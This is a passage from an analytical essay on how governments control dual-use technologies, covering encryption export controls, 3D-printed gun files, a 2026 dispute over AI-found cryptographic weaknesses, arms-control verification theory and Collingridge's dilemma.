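In nanotechnology, he thought it quite likely that engineers would have "assemblers", machines that build products molecule by molecule, within 20 years. After 26 years, nobody has made one that can copy itself and survive outside a laboratory. Chipmaking, the tiny-scale manufacturing that did succeed, needs some of the most expensive factories in the world.

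Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. AI software has kept up with that forecast better than robots have. But training the best models takes huge data centres, whereas Joy predicted that large facilities would not be needed. He was right about copying, since anyone can download an open-weight model once its developer publishes it.

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had ignored everything around the technology. They argued that anything that reproduces depends on its surroundings, which people can change, as they did when they improved sanitation to stop disease. This is a good argument about nanomachines, which would start out fragile, but it is less reassuring about a virus, which could kill a great many people before anyone changed the conditions that let it spread. Brown and Duguid were also too confident about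 AI's limits, since they thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's grasp of language.

Joy's argument doesn't distinguish the cost of developing a technology from the cost of copying it. Chips and AI models are both expensive to develop, but only the models are cheap to copy. Encryption is cheap to develop and to copy, so it tests his argument better than any of his own examples.

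### Encryption as a munition

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes. Van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* describes how Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman then found a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was uneasy about such research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' institute that a talk on related work by Hellman's group might break export law. Lawyers at Hellman's university looked into it, and the talk went ahead.

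The US government controlled encryption mainly through export law, which classed it as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. In the early 1990s officials readily approved only products with short keys, usually of 40 bits. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that could test about 90 billion keys a second.

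| Key length | Possible keys | Time for the 1998 machine to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (the US government standard at the time) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

In June 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let anyone with a home computer encrypt email with long keys. Copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Export rules exempted books, so people could legally post the book abroad and scan the code back into a computer. The State Department told another programmer, Phil Karn, that he could export a cryptography textbook freely but would need a licence to export a disk containing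 the book's code.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried to give encryption the physical control point it lacked with the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each store half of that key, so that police with a warrant could collect both halves and listen in. But using the chip was voluntary, so people could use encryption software instead, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt.

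The Clipper chip sent a block of data identifying the key police needed to fetch, but receiving chips checked that block with only a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the block by guessing, in about 2^16 (65,536) attempts on average. The administration had largely given up on Clipper by 1996.

### What the courts decided

In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent the State Department an encryption program called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he later sued. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel ruled for him, two to one. According to EFF's *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, the court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the rules against publishing it were unconstitutional.

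The victory was narrower than it sounds. Internet Library, which summarises court decisions, explains that the rules failed because they lacked procedural safeguards, such as a deadline for deciding an appeal. A better-drafted licensing system might have survived. IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* notes that the court also withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they could decide it. In 2000, another appeals court found that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were lawful.

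The new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, let companies export most encryption products after a single technical review and let people post source code online if they notified the government. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the computer industry saw this as a victory. Both had an interest in the outcome, since they worked at Sun, which sold computers abroad. Some politicians wanted controls back after the terrorist attacks of 2001, but the rules survived, as the title of Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* indicates.

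### Files escaped, but companies obeyed

Controls on copying the encryption program PGP failed almost at once. It had reached other countries eight years before the Bernstein ruling, so free speech law can't explain how it got there. People could copy it for free and send it over phone lines, which customs officers could not inspect.

Controls on companies lasted much longer. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered Americans 128-bit encryption keys and most foreigners 40-bit ones. Few people install special software to encrypt their messages, so for most of the decade the export rules limited how well ordinary people outside the United States could protect themselves. The government had some success in keeping the use of strong encryption below what it would otherwise have been.

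That success ended for commercial reasons. Online shops and banks needed strong encryption, and American firms were losing sales to foreign rivals who could supply it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The policy also weakened security long afterward. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak "export" keys, which programmers had never removed.

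*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries* (Diffie and Landau, 2007) argues that the failings of export law in cryptography are typical of export law in general. If so, the failure to control cryptography had less to do with its being information than it seems. But PGP was freely available, so countries did not have to steal or buy it, as several did with centrifuge technology.

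Some controls on encryption survived. Governments still license the export of specialised military encryption equipment, and American companies still can't freely sell encryption to embargoed countries. Governments also put pressure on firms, which have offices and staff that a court can reach. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest optional protection for cloud backups from British users after the British government secretly ordered it to provide access. Most people will never encrypt files themselves before uploading them, though British users could still do so.

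### Guns from a file

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted files for a plastic pistol that anyone could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told him to take them down, citing the same arms regulations that it had applied to Snuffle. He complied, but copies stayed on other sites. The Commerce Department now requires a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly, but such files are still easy to find.

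A gun file is less useful on its own than PGP was, because its owner still needs a printer, some metal parts and ammunition. When Japanese police arrested Yoshitomo Imura in 2014 for printing guns, they found no bullets. Japan strictly controls ammunition, which the file could not supply. In the United States ammunition is easy to buy, but so are better guns, and printing appeals mainly to hobbyists and to people who couldn't pass a background check or want a gun without a serial number.

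People can evade even controls on ammunition. The man who killed Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, in 2022 had made both the gun and its ammunition himself, without a 3D printer. Some officials have tried to control printers instead. In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney asked one manufacturer to install software that recognises gun parts and stops the printer from making them. Such software resembles the screening built into DNA synthesisers, and owners can get around either by altering their machines.

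### The code-breaking dispute of 2026

In the 1990s the American government wanted to stop strong codes from spreading. In 2026 it worries that methods of breaking codes will spread, now that AI models have become good at cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in encryption. Like the codes, these methods are just information.

Companies published some of these attacks. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing was nearly ideal. The world is moving to "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to resist future quantum computers, so it helps to find bad schemes before anyone depends on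 them.

Later discoveries did affect systems in use, and the companies reported them privately. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), officials saw no immediate threat, but researchers expected attacks to improve. The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work.

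Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) responded on 5 December with a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

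It remains unclear what the government asked for and who complied. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article said that the administration asked for a pause, but that it was unclear whether all the companies agreed. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

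*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so a pause would not stop an adversary from finding the same weakness. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies, which cite her approvingly, would also rather not pause. But events support her on one point, because the NSA's warning in December followed the companies' disclosures, and they would have had less to disclose if they had stopped looking for weaknesses.

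The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. If rivals are more likely to steal an attack than to find it themselves, each new result in an American laboratory adds to the danger. But if they are about to find it anyway, a pause mainly deprives defenders of warning. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because the companies have also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries.

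### How long can a discovery stay secret?

Secrecy about mathematics has worked before, when few people were looking. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the public-key system that three MIT researchers published in 1977. GCHQ revealed his work only in 1997. IBM's designers knew by 1974 about a powerful method of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept quiet at the NSA's request. Academics published it around 1990. The public-key system therefore stayed out of public view for about four years, and differential cryptanalysis for about sixteen. Secrets may last longer than these cases suggest, since outsiders can't count the ones that haven't come out.

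The chance of keeping a secret falls as the number of capable groups grows, just as the chance of avoiding misuse does. If each outside group has an independent 20 per cent chance of making the discovery in a given year, a secret has a 51 per cent chance of lasting the year with three such groups, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance with 30. The 20 per cent figure is hypothetical. Two companies recently found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that the chance is high for groups with models as good as theirs, though it may be close to zero for everyone else.

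The number of capable groups could also jump, because a company that releases a model able to find the attack gives that ability to all its users. Keeping the method secret then does little good unless the model's safeguards hold. Officials also can't tell the world to change its encryption without hinting that a weakness exists, though that hint is much less useful than a working attack. Szilard faces a similar problem in Bostrom's example when he tries to silence other physicists.

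Information is easiest to keep secret when few people could work it out and those who have it don't want it to spread. PGP met neither condition, because the mathematics was already public and its author wanted everyone to have a copy. The weaknesses found in 2026 seem to meet both for now. Unlike a gun file, they also have to stay secret only for a limited time, because an attack stops working on new messages once people change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Messages already recorded will stay vulnerable, and *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock it later.

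## Does telling military from civilian use matter more than production requirements?

Encryption was hard to control because anyone could copy it and because the same software protected armies, banks and private letters. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that this kind of overlap explains much about which weapons governments manage to limit by treaty. Nearly every weapon relies on technology that also has civilian uses, so dual use alone can't explain why some treaties succeed and others fail. Vaynman and Volpe therefore examine how easily outsiders can tell the military and civilian uses apart, and how many uses there are.

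### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is their term for how easily an outsider can tell whether a country is using a technology for military or peaceful purposes. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how separately the military and civilian versions are developed, where and how countries deploy them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has heavy armour and large guns, and shipyards build it differently, but many military drones look just like civilian ones.

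Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost (the cost of making and fielding one more unit), because people find more uses for cheap things. Aircraft are highly integrated, but long-range rockets aren't, because they are expensive and do little except launch satellites and deliver warheads.

Distinguishability determines how much monitoring a treaty needs. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to go inside facilities rather than watch from outside. Integration determines how much those inspectors learn that is unrelated to the treaty. In a drone factory, they might discover how a commercial rival makes its power systems, or which plants to bomb in a war. In an enrichment plant, they would learn little about the host's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this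 is why so many countries accept nuclear inspections.

Combining the two properties gives four zones. The counts below come from their data.

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Permissive zone, e.g. long-range rockets since 1970: 2 episodes, both with agreements | Disclosure constraint, e.g. warships: 16 episodes, all with agreements |
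| **Hard to tell apart** | Detection constraint, e.g. nuclear technology: 6 episodes, 3 with agreements | Dead zone, e.g. cyber weapons: 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

Under the detection constraint, governments need intrusive inspections but can usually allow them safely. Under the disclosure constraint, they rely on their own spies and satellites, or restrict where inspectors can go. The peace treaty between Israel and Egypt, for example, let inspectors count weapons only in certain areas. In the dead zone, governments need inspections that they can't safely accept.

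To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as platforms for weapons, since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the full text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five technologies changed so much that they count as two episodes each, making 29 episodes in all. For each episode, they wrote a case study, rated the technology and examined any negotiations. They judge that the evidence strongly supports their theory in 23 episodes, moderately supports it in one and is neutral in five.

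### Rockets that stopped looking like missiles

Long-range rockets are a useful case because they changed zones. Early space rockets were often missiles carrying a different load. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a modified R-7 missile, and the United States put its early Mercury capsules into orbit on modified Atlas missiles.

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. Either country could have turned a stock of space rockets into missiles, so the proposal covered space rockets too. Each country would declare its rocket factories, give notice of launches, let foreign observers examine each rocket before launch and explain what it was for. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and the talks failed.

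By the early 1970s, military missiles and space rockets were much easier to tell apart. Militaries had moved missiles into underground silos, where they could survive an attack and launch at short notice. Space rockets had grown larger, still mostly used liquid fuel, and took off from well-known pads after days of preparation. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit intercontinental missiles.

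An earlier article by Andrew Coe and Vaynman, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), instead attributes the same success to better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by December 1962. It struggled to tell the Soviet space and missile programmes apart because they shared rockets and launch sites. By 1971 analysts could separate them easily, which they attributed to differences in the rockets and sites.

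Both changes were probably necessary, since a government needed satellites to see the missiles and had to be able to recognise them to count them. The terms also changed, from a freeze that would have required checks on what factories made to SALT I's limits on launchers such as silos, which are much easier to count from orbit.

Politics mattered as well. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the Soviet Union was behind in 1964, expected to catch up soon and didn't want limits before then. There are also signs that the United States wouldn't have carried out its own proposal. American officials worried that inspections might reveal sensitive details of their warheads and privately decided that letting inspectors into such factories wasn't in their interest. This complicates the low integration rating, because it suggests that a technology with few uses can still have secrets worth protecting.

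### Space systems that became harder to read

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon but has no inspections. Satellites were simple then, and an American analyst showed in 1969 that anyone could often work out what a Soviet satellite was for by studying its orbit and radio signals.

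In the 1970s both countries built spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to other objects. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Meanwhile, armies came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and other businesses began using them too.

Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79 and in the late 1980s. In the first round, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted they would never use it as a weapon, but they couldn't find an acceptable way to let the Soviets check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban, because many spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It added that inspections might expose military secrets and interfere with civilian uses of space.

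The anti-satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which counts against some historians' view that worsening relations between the superpowers were to blame. The two governments signed SALT II, which limited missiles, in June 1979. They also agreed missile treaties with inspections in 1987 and 1991, still without settling anything on anti-satellite weapons. This comparison is the best evidence in *Dual Use Deception* because it covers different technologies but the same rivals in the same period.

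This evidence isn't conclusive, since a government that wants to keep a weapon can always say a ban would be impossible to verify. The Reagan administration was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which it tested successfully in 1985. A simpler explanation for the 1967 treaty is that American officials thought missiles were a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a nuclear bomb than satellites, so neither country gave up much by keeping bombs out of orbit.

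For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour instead of possession. A rule against destroying satellites, for example, wouldn't require anyone to decide which spacecraft could destroy one. But other countries could respond only after the damage was done.

### How much do the 29 episodes prove?

The simplest test is whether governments reached any agreement at all. They did in all 18 episodes where the technology's military and civilian uses were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the 11 where they were hard to tell apart. Integration predicts agreement much less well. Among the 11 hard cases, governments reached agreements on three of the six technologies with few uses and one of the five with many. If the four agreements had been distributed at random, at least three would have been among those six about 35 per cent of the time. The evidence for integration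 comes mostly from how officials designed inspections and what they said about them.

Even the result for distinguishability depends on ratings by authors who knew how the negotiations had ended. Chemical weapons and biological weapons since 1953 are both rated as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons under the detection constraint. Only the chemical treaty has inspections, so the zones fit the outcomes, but the identical ratings don't explain why the two belong in different zones.

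Aircraft are another doubtful case. *Dual Use Deception* treats military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones from 1903 to 2020. But Coe and Vaynman had found that governments between the world wars couldn't agree on limits partly because they couldn't separate military from civilian aviation. Splitting aircraft into two episodes would probably have helped the theory, by adding an early failure to the dead zone. But if two works that share an author can rate aircraft differently, other experts might well disagree about many more ratings.

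Some predictions are also vague enough to be hard to disprove. Vaynman and Volpe predict "modest" prospects for agreement under the detection constraint, so they count both the failed missile freeze and the successful nuclear treaty as strong support. They do the same with the absence of treaties on motor vehicles, although they list no attempt to negotiate one. Yet they left out semiconductors partly to avoid this kind of easy support.

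Many of the agreements were weak. In three of the 18, the winners of a war imposed terms on the losers, though Vaynman and Volpe sensibly rate those as neutral. They count submarines as strong support, but the 1899 Hague conference rejected a ban on them, the naval powers failed to agree on limits in 1922, and Germany evaded its ban under the Treaty of Versailles. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that required verification. These were the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty, now abandoned, that limited conventional forces in Europe.

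An agreement also doesn't mean a technology is governed. Machine guns and artillery are easy to recognise, and both are covered by agreements, but armies everywhere still have them.

### The temptation to cheat

Coe and Vaynman give a more general account of why governments so rarely limit their weapons. In their model, one country can arm in secret while its rival watches. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the first country will keep to a deal if

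[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

*k* is the cost of trying to arm during one period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The rival always notices a success, and notices a failed attempt with probability τ. *S* is the most the cheater can lose if the deal collapses, and *G* is what it gains from the new weapon. The left side is the expected loss from being caught, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

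Suppose that *S* is 3, *G* is 6, *k* is 0.3 and λ is 0.3. The rival then has to detect at least 29 per cent of failed attempts. If arming cost twice as much, 14 per cent would be enough. If the cost stayed the same but each attempt were half as likely to succeed, 6 per cent would be enough. These numbers are invented, and *S* and *G* would also change in the full model, but they show how production requirements can make a treaty easier to keep, because governments can accept less monitoring when a weapon is slow and expensive to make.

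Inspectors could in principle detect almost everything if a country let them go anywhere at any time. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections carried no security risk, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors may learn enough to make attacking the inspected country attractive. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it makes the inspected country unsafe.

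The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem because battleships took years to build, usually in plain sight, so spies could monitor compliance. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it didn't want France to find out.

The risk of admitting inspectors depends on the country as well as the technology. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Other countries admit nuclear inspectors without much fear of a coup, so integration doesn't account for everything a government might lose by letting them in.

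Better inspection methods can also reduce the risk. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. Negotiators later settled on narrower access and a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

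### Would anyone want the agreement?

All this assumes that governments would want a deal if they could verify compliance. Trager doubts that they often would, and thinks that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit the power of powerful states. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their aims, and says that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect negotiations.

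This explains the ban on bombs in orbit better than it explains the missile treaties. Intercontinental missiles were among the superpowers' most important weapons, yet both sides accepted limits on them. The 1987 treaty abolished a whole class of useful missiles. But governments sometimes negotiate for reasons other than restraint. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) separates three aims: disarmament, stability and gaining an advantage over the other side. He argues that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. An agreement can therefore suit two governments that both intend to keep competing.

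*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* combines several of these explanations in a list of four conditions that help arms control succeed: a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, a weapon that seems more horrible than useful, a way to check compliance, and few states whose agreement is needed. Production requirements affect the last condition, because if only two countries can make a weapon, only those two need to agree to a treaty on it.

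Domestic politics may determine when agreements happen. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make an agreement possible and affect how intrusive its monitoring is. Technology changes more slowly than governments do, so it can't easily explain why talks fail one year and succeed a few years later.

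### Where production requirements come in

Vaynman and Volpe don't rate production requirements separately, so their results can't show that distinguishability matters more. They do consider marginal cost, as part of integration. An expensive technology tends to have fewer uses, so inspectors see fewer things the treaty doesn't cover. High production costs therefore make a technology easier to govern in this way as well as by keeping the number of producers low.

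The history of drones suggests that cheap production can make both problems worse. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian drones as easy to tell apart before 2006, and governments had reached agreements limiting drones. Commercial competition then made small drones much cheaper, and people found many new uses for them. Military and civilian models became hard to tell apart, and later proposals for limits failed.

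The list's biggest gap is that it leaves out components and means of production, where control points usually are. Vaynman and Volpe give rough ratings for 12 of the excluded technologies, and ten of these, including high-performance computers and 3D printing, would fall in the dead zone. They do consider means of production for nuclear weapons, rating the ability to produce fissile material instead of the bomb itself. A finished bomb is easy to distinguish from a civilian product, so rating the bomb would have put nuclear weapons in a different zone.

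Being able to tell military from civilian use seems to matter more when countries that can already build a weapon want to limit one another, as with battleships and missiles. Production requirements matter more for keeping a weapon away from everyone else, including terrorist groups that would never sign a treaty.

Controlling production still becomes much harder when civilian industry needs the same equipment. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had sweeping powers over some 7,000 German factories, but they struggled to tell weapons-making machines from civilian ones. The company Rheinmetall made artillery while claiming to develop railway equipment. Nuclear inspectors have an easier job because enrichment plants are few and have little civilian use beyond making reactor fuel.

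## Why is control hard both before and after a danger is known?

Inspectors can look only for dangers that somebody has recognised, and people often recognise a danger only after they depend on the technology that causes it. The British academic David Collingridge made this problem famous in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, he added, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

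### Too early, then too late

Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects on social life. Today the effects are easy to see, but whole cities depend on cars.

Collingridge thought a technology's effects are hard to predict early on because they depend on so many things, such as which products firms make with it and how people change their habits. He considered this ignorance worse than ordinary risk. A gambler knows the six ways a die can land, but someone in 1908 couldn't have listed the possible effects of cars, let alone given each a probability. He therefore rejected decision theory's standard method of weighting each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the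 action with the best average.

Control is hard after a danger is known mainly because technologies become entrenched. They come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling describe several further causes that Collingridge identified and later writers have mostly neglected. Competing firms or countries may all try to improve the same design, so nobody develops an alternative. Experts tend to serve the large organisations that commission their work, and to be too optimistic. Big projects such as nuclear power stations take years to build and need special infrastructure, so mistakes are discovered late and are expensive to fix.

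Forecasts can also entrench a technology, through what Collingridge called the "hedging circle". Energy planners fear shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then use more electricity because there is plenty of it, so the forecast seems to have been right.

### Technologies that are cheap to be wrong about

Genus and Stirling found that many people who cite Collingridge discuss only his dilemma in their writing on "responsible innovation", a movement that wants researchers and funders to think about social effects early on. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct instead of trying to predict better. By "easy to correct" he meant that people can discover and undo a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage in the meantime.

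He preferred many small power stations to a few huge ones, and low fixed costs to high ones. He wanted governments to keep alternatives available, proceed in small steps and keep looking for errors long after a technology was in use. By 1992 he was arguing that every affected group should have a veto. He accepted that all this costs money, since small units lose economies of scale.

Croy objects that nobody can know early on how much flexibility is worth. If engineers in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have judged the value of a system for monitoring it. Someone who is ignorant of the risks has no reason to prefer the correctable option, because the mistakes might be rare or trivial. Collingridge's answer was that we can judge flexibility from the technology itself, without predicting how it will interact with the world. That seems right for comparing technologies, since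 a large dam predictably takes longer to build than a small pump, but it doesn't settle how much flexibility is worth. Croy proposes, more modestly, that at least some of the options under development should be correctable.

Other critics question how Collingridge framed the dilemma. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find three assumptions in it, about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge never says exactly when "early" ends and "late" begins. He also imagines someone controlling a technology from outside, which leaves out the researchers who shape it from within. Liebert and Schmidt argue that much research now has a practical purpose from the start, so people can debate that purpose before there are any effects to measure. Such debate should help with intended uses, but much less with unintended side effects. Liebert and Schmidt also worry that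 applying Collingridge's criteria strictly could stop new technologies altogether.

Small steps are also a poor fit for urgent problems. Genus and Stirling give the example of climate change, which seems to demand large changes quickly. Learning from mistakes is also no use when the first mistake could be a catastrophe, such as the release of a highly contagious pathogen.

### New technologies with familiar dangers

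Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people can understand a new technology's dangers even when they don't understand the technology well, contrary to what Collingridge assumed. For example, a new factory process may release a pollutant that toxicologists have understood for decades, since even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table". Foresight therefore depends on whether people know the mechanism of harm, which may be much older than the technology.

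Cars illustrate both views. Doctors already knew in 1908 that carbon monoxide, which is in exhaust fumes, was poisonous. But nobody knew how exhaust fumes formed the smog over Los Angeles until the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked it out around 1950. A government in 1908 could have foreseen the danger of poisoning, but not of smog.

Parson describes three types of risk that rich democracies have managed fairly well and three that they have found harder.

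| Type of risk | Record | Why | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar harm | Good, though often late | People can measure the pollutant and know how to regulate it | Exhaust and smoke from burning fuel |
| Complex systems with built-in precaution | Good | Failures are hard to predict, but competent organisations run the systems and nearly everyone accepts strict rules | Nuclear power, airliners |
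| Extreme risks from research | Good, or lucky | Nobody can estimate the risk well, but funders can pause the work | Recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses, particle colliders |
| Newly discovered harm | Slow and contentious | Scientists disagree at first, and established industries resist | Smog, acid rain, CFCs |
| Harm that depends on how people react | Difficult | Behaviour is hard to predict, and restricting it can threaten liberty | Smartphones, genetic enhancement of children |
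| Vaguely defined technologies | Difficult | One name covers many activities with different risks | Nanotechnology, synthetic biology, AI |

Even with familiar harms, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they required cleaner ones. Parson thinks advocates of control usually lose the first dispute or two and win later, once the pollution has grown and engineers have shown they can reduce it. Acting late works only if the damage is neither sudden nor permanent.

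Nuclear power is a surprising success, given that Collingridge regarded it as the clearest case of his dilemma. Engineers can't predict every way a reactor might fail, so they add several layers of protection. If three safety systems fail independently, each in one emergency out of a hundred, all three fail together in only one out of a million. But a single event can disable several systems at once, as the tsunami at Fukushima did in 2011 when it flooded the backup generators.

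Parson imagines replacing America's coal power stations with Chernobyl-style reactors. He attributes about 35 early deaths to the 1986 accident and expects 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Three such accidents a year would kill about 12,100 people, slightly fewer than the 13,200 deaths he attributes to American coal power in 2010. The result depends on the cancer estimate, however. With an earlier UN figure of 10,000 deaths, three accidents a year would be more than twice as deadly as coal. The comparison also covers only accidents, and Parson counts nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons among the most serious unresolved risks.

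The research cases are harder to judge. Funders could stop the work while experts assessed it, and researchers in these fields form small groups whose members know one another. But Parson admits that the assessments may have been closer to a ritual, and that the decisions to go ahead may have been a gamble that turned out well.

A rule that covers a whole vaguely labeled category restricts harmless work and misses dangerous work. For example, Parson says that researchers have easily got around clumsy laws against cloning because small technical advances fell outside the wording.

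Understanding a danger early doesn't guarantee control either, as climate change shows. Scientists have understood its basic mechanism for more than a century, and they confirmed its potential importance two or three decades before politicians took it up. Parson blames the continuing dispute mainly on opponents of regulation with interests to protect. He devised his six types after seeing how the cases had gone, so they would be more convincing if they correctly predicted which new risks will be hard to manage.

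Parson proposes imposing controls before the evidence is firm and letting officials tighten or loosen them as they learn. This applies Collingridge's remedy to the rules as well as to the technology. Parson acknowledges that it would also shift power from elected bodies to technical agencies.

### What is it worth to know early?

Foresight and correctability can partly replace each other. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but with probability 0.2 it also does harm of 60 in each period that people use it. They learn whether it is harmful only after using it for one period, and can then withdraw it at a cost of *K*.

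In the first period, deploying the technology is worth 10 − 0.2 × 60, or −2 on average. In the second, it yields another 10 if it is harmless. If it is harmful, people withdraw it and pay *K*, provided *K* is less than the 50 they would lose by carrying on. The total is

−2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2*K* = 6 − 0.2*K*.

A ban is worth 0, so deployment is better only if *K* is below 30. Finding out about the danger means accepting a loss of 2 in the first period.

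If people knew from the start whether the technology was harmful, they would deploy it only when it was safe, which is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. The value of knowing early is 16 minus the best they could do without knowing.

| Cost of withdrawal, *K* | Value of deploying | Best choice without early knowledge | Value of perfect early knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Deploy | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | Deploy | 12 |
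| 30 | 0 | Either | 16 |
| 40 | −2 | Ban | 16 |

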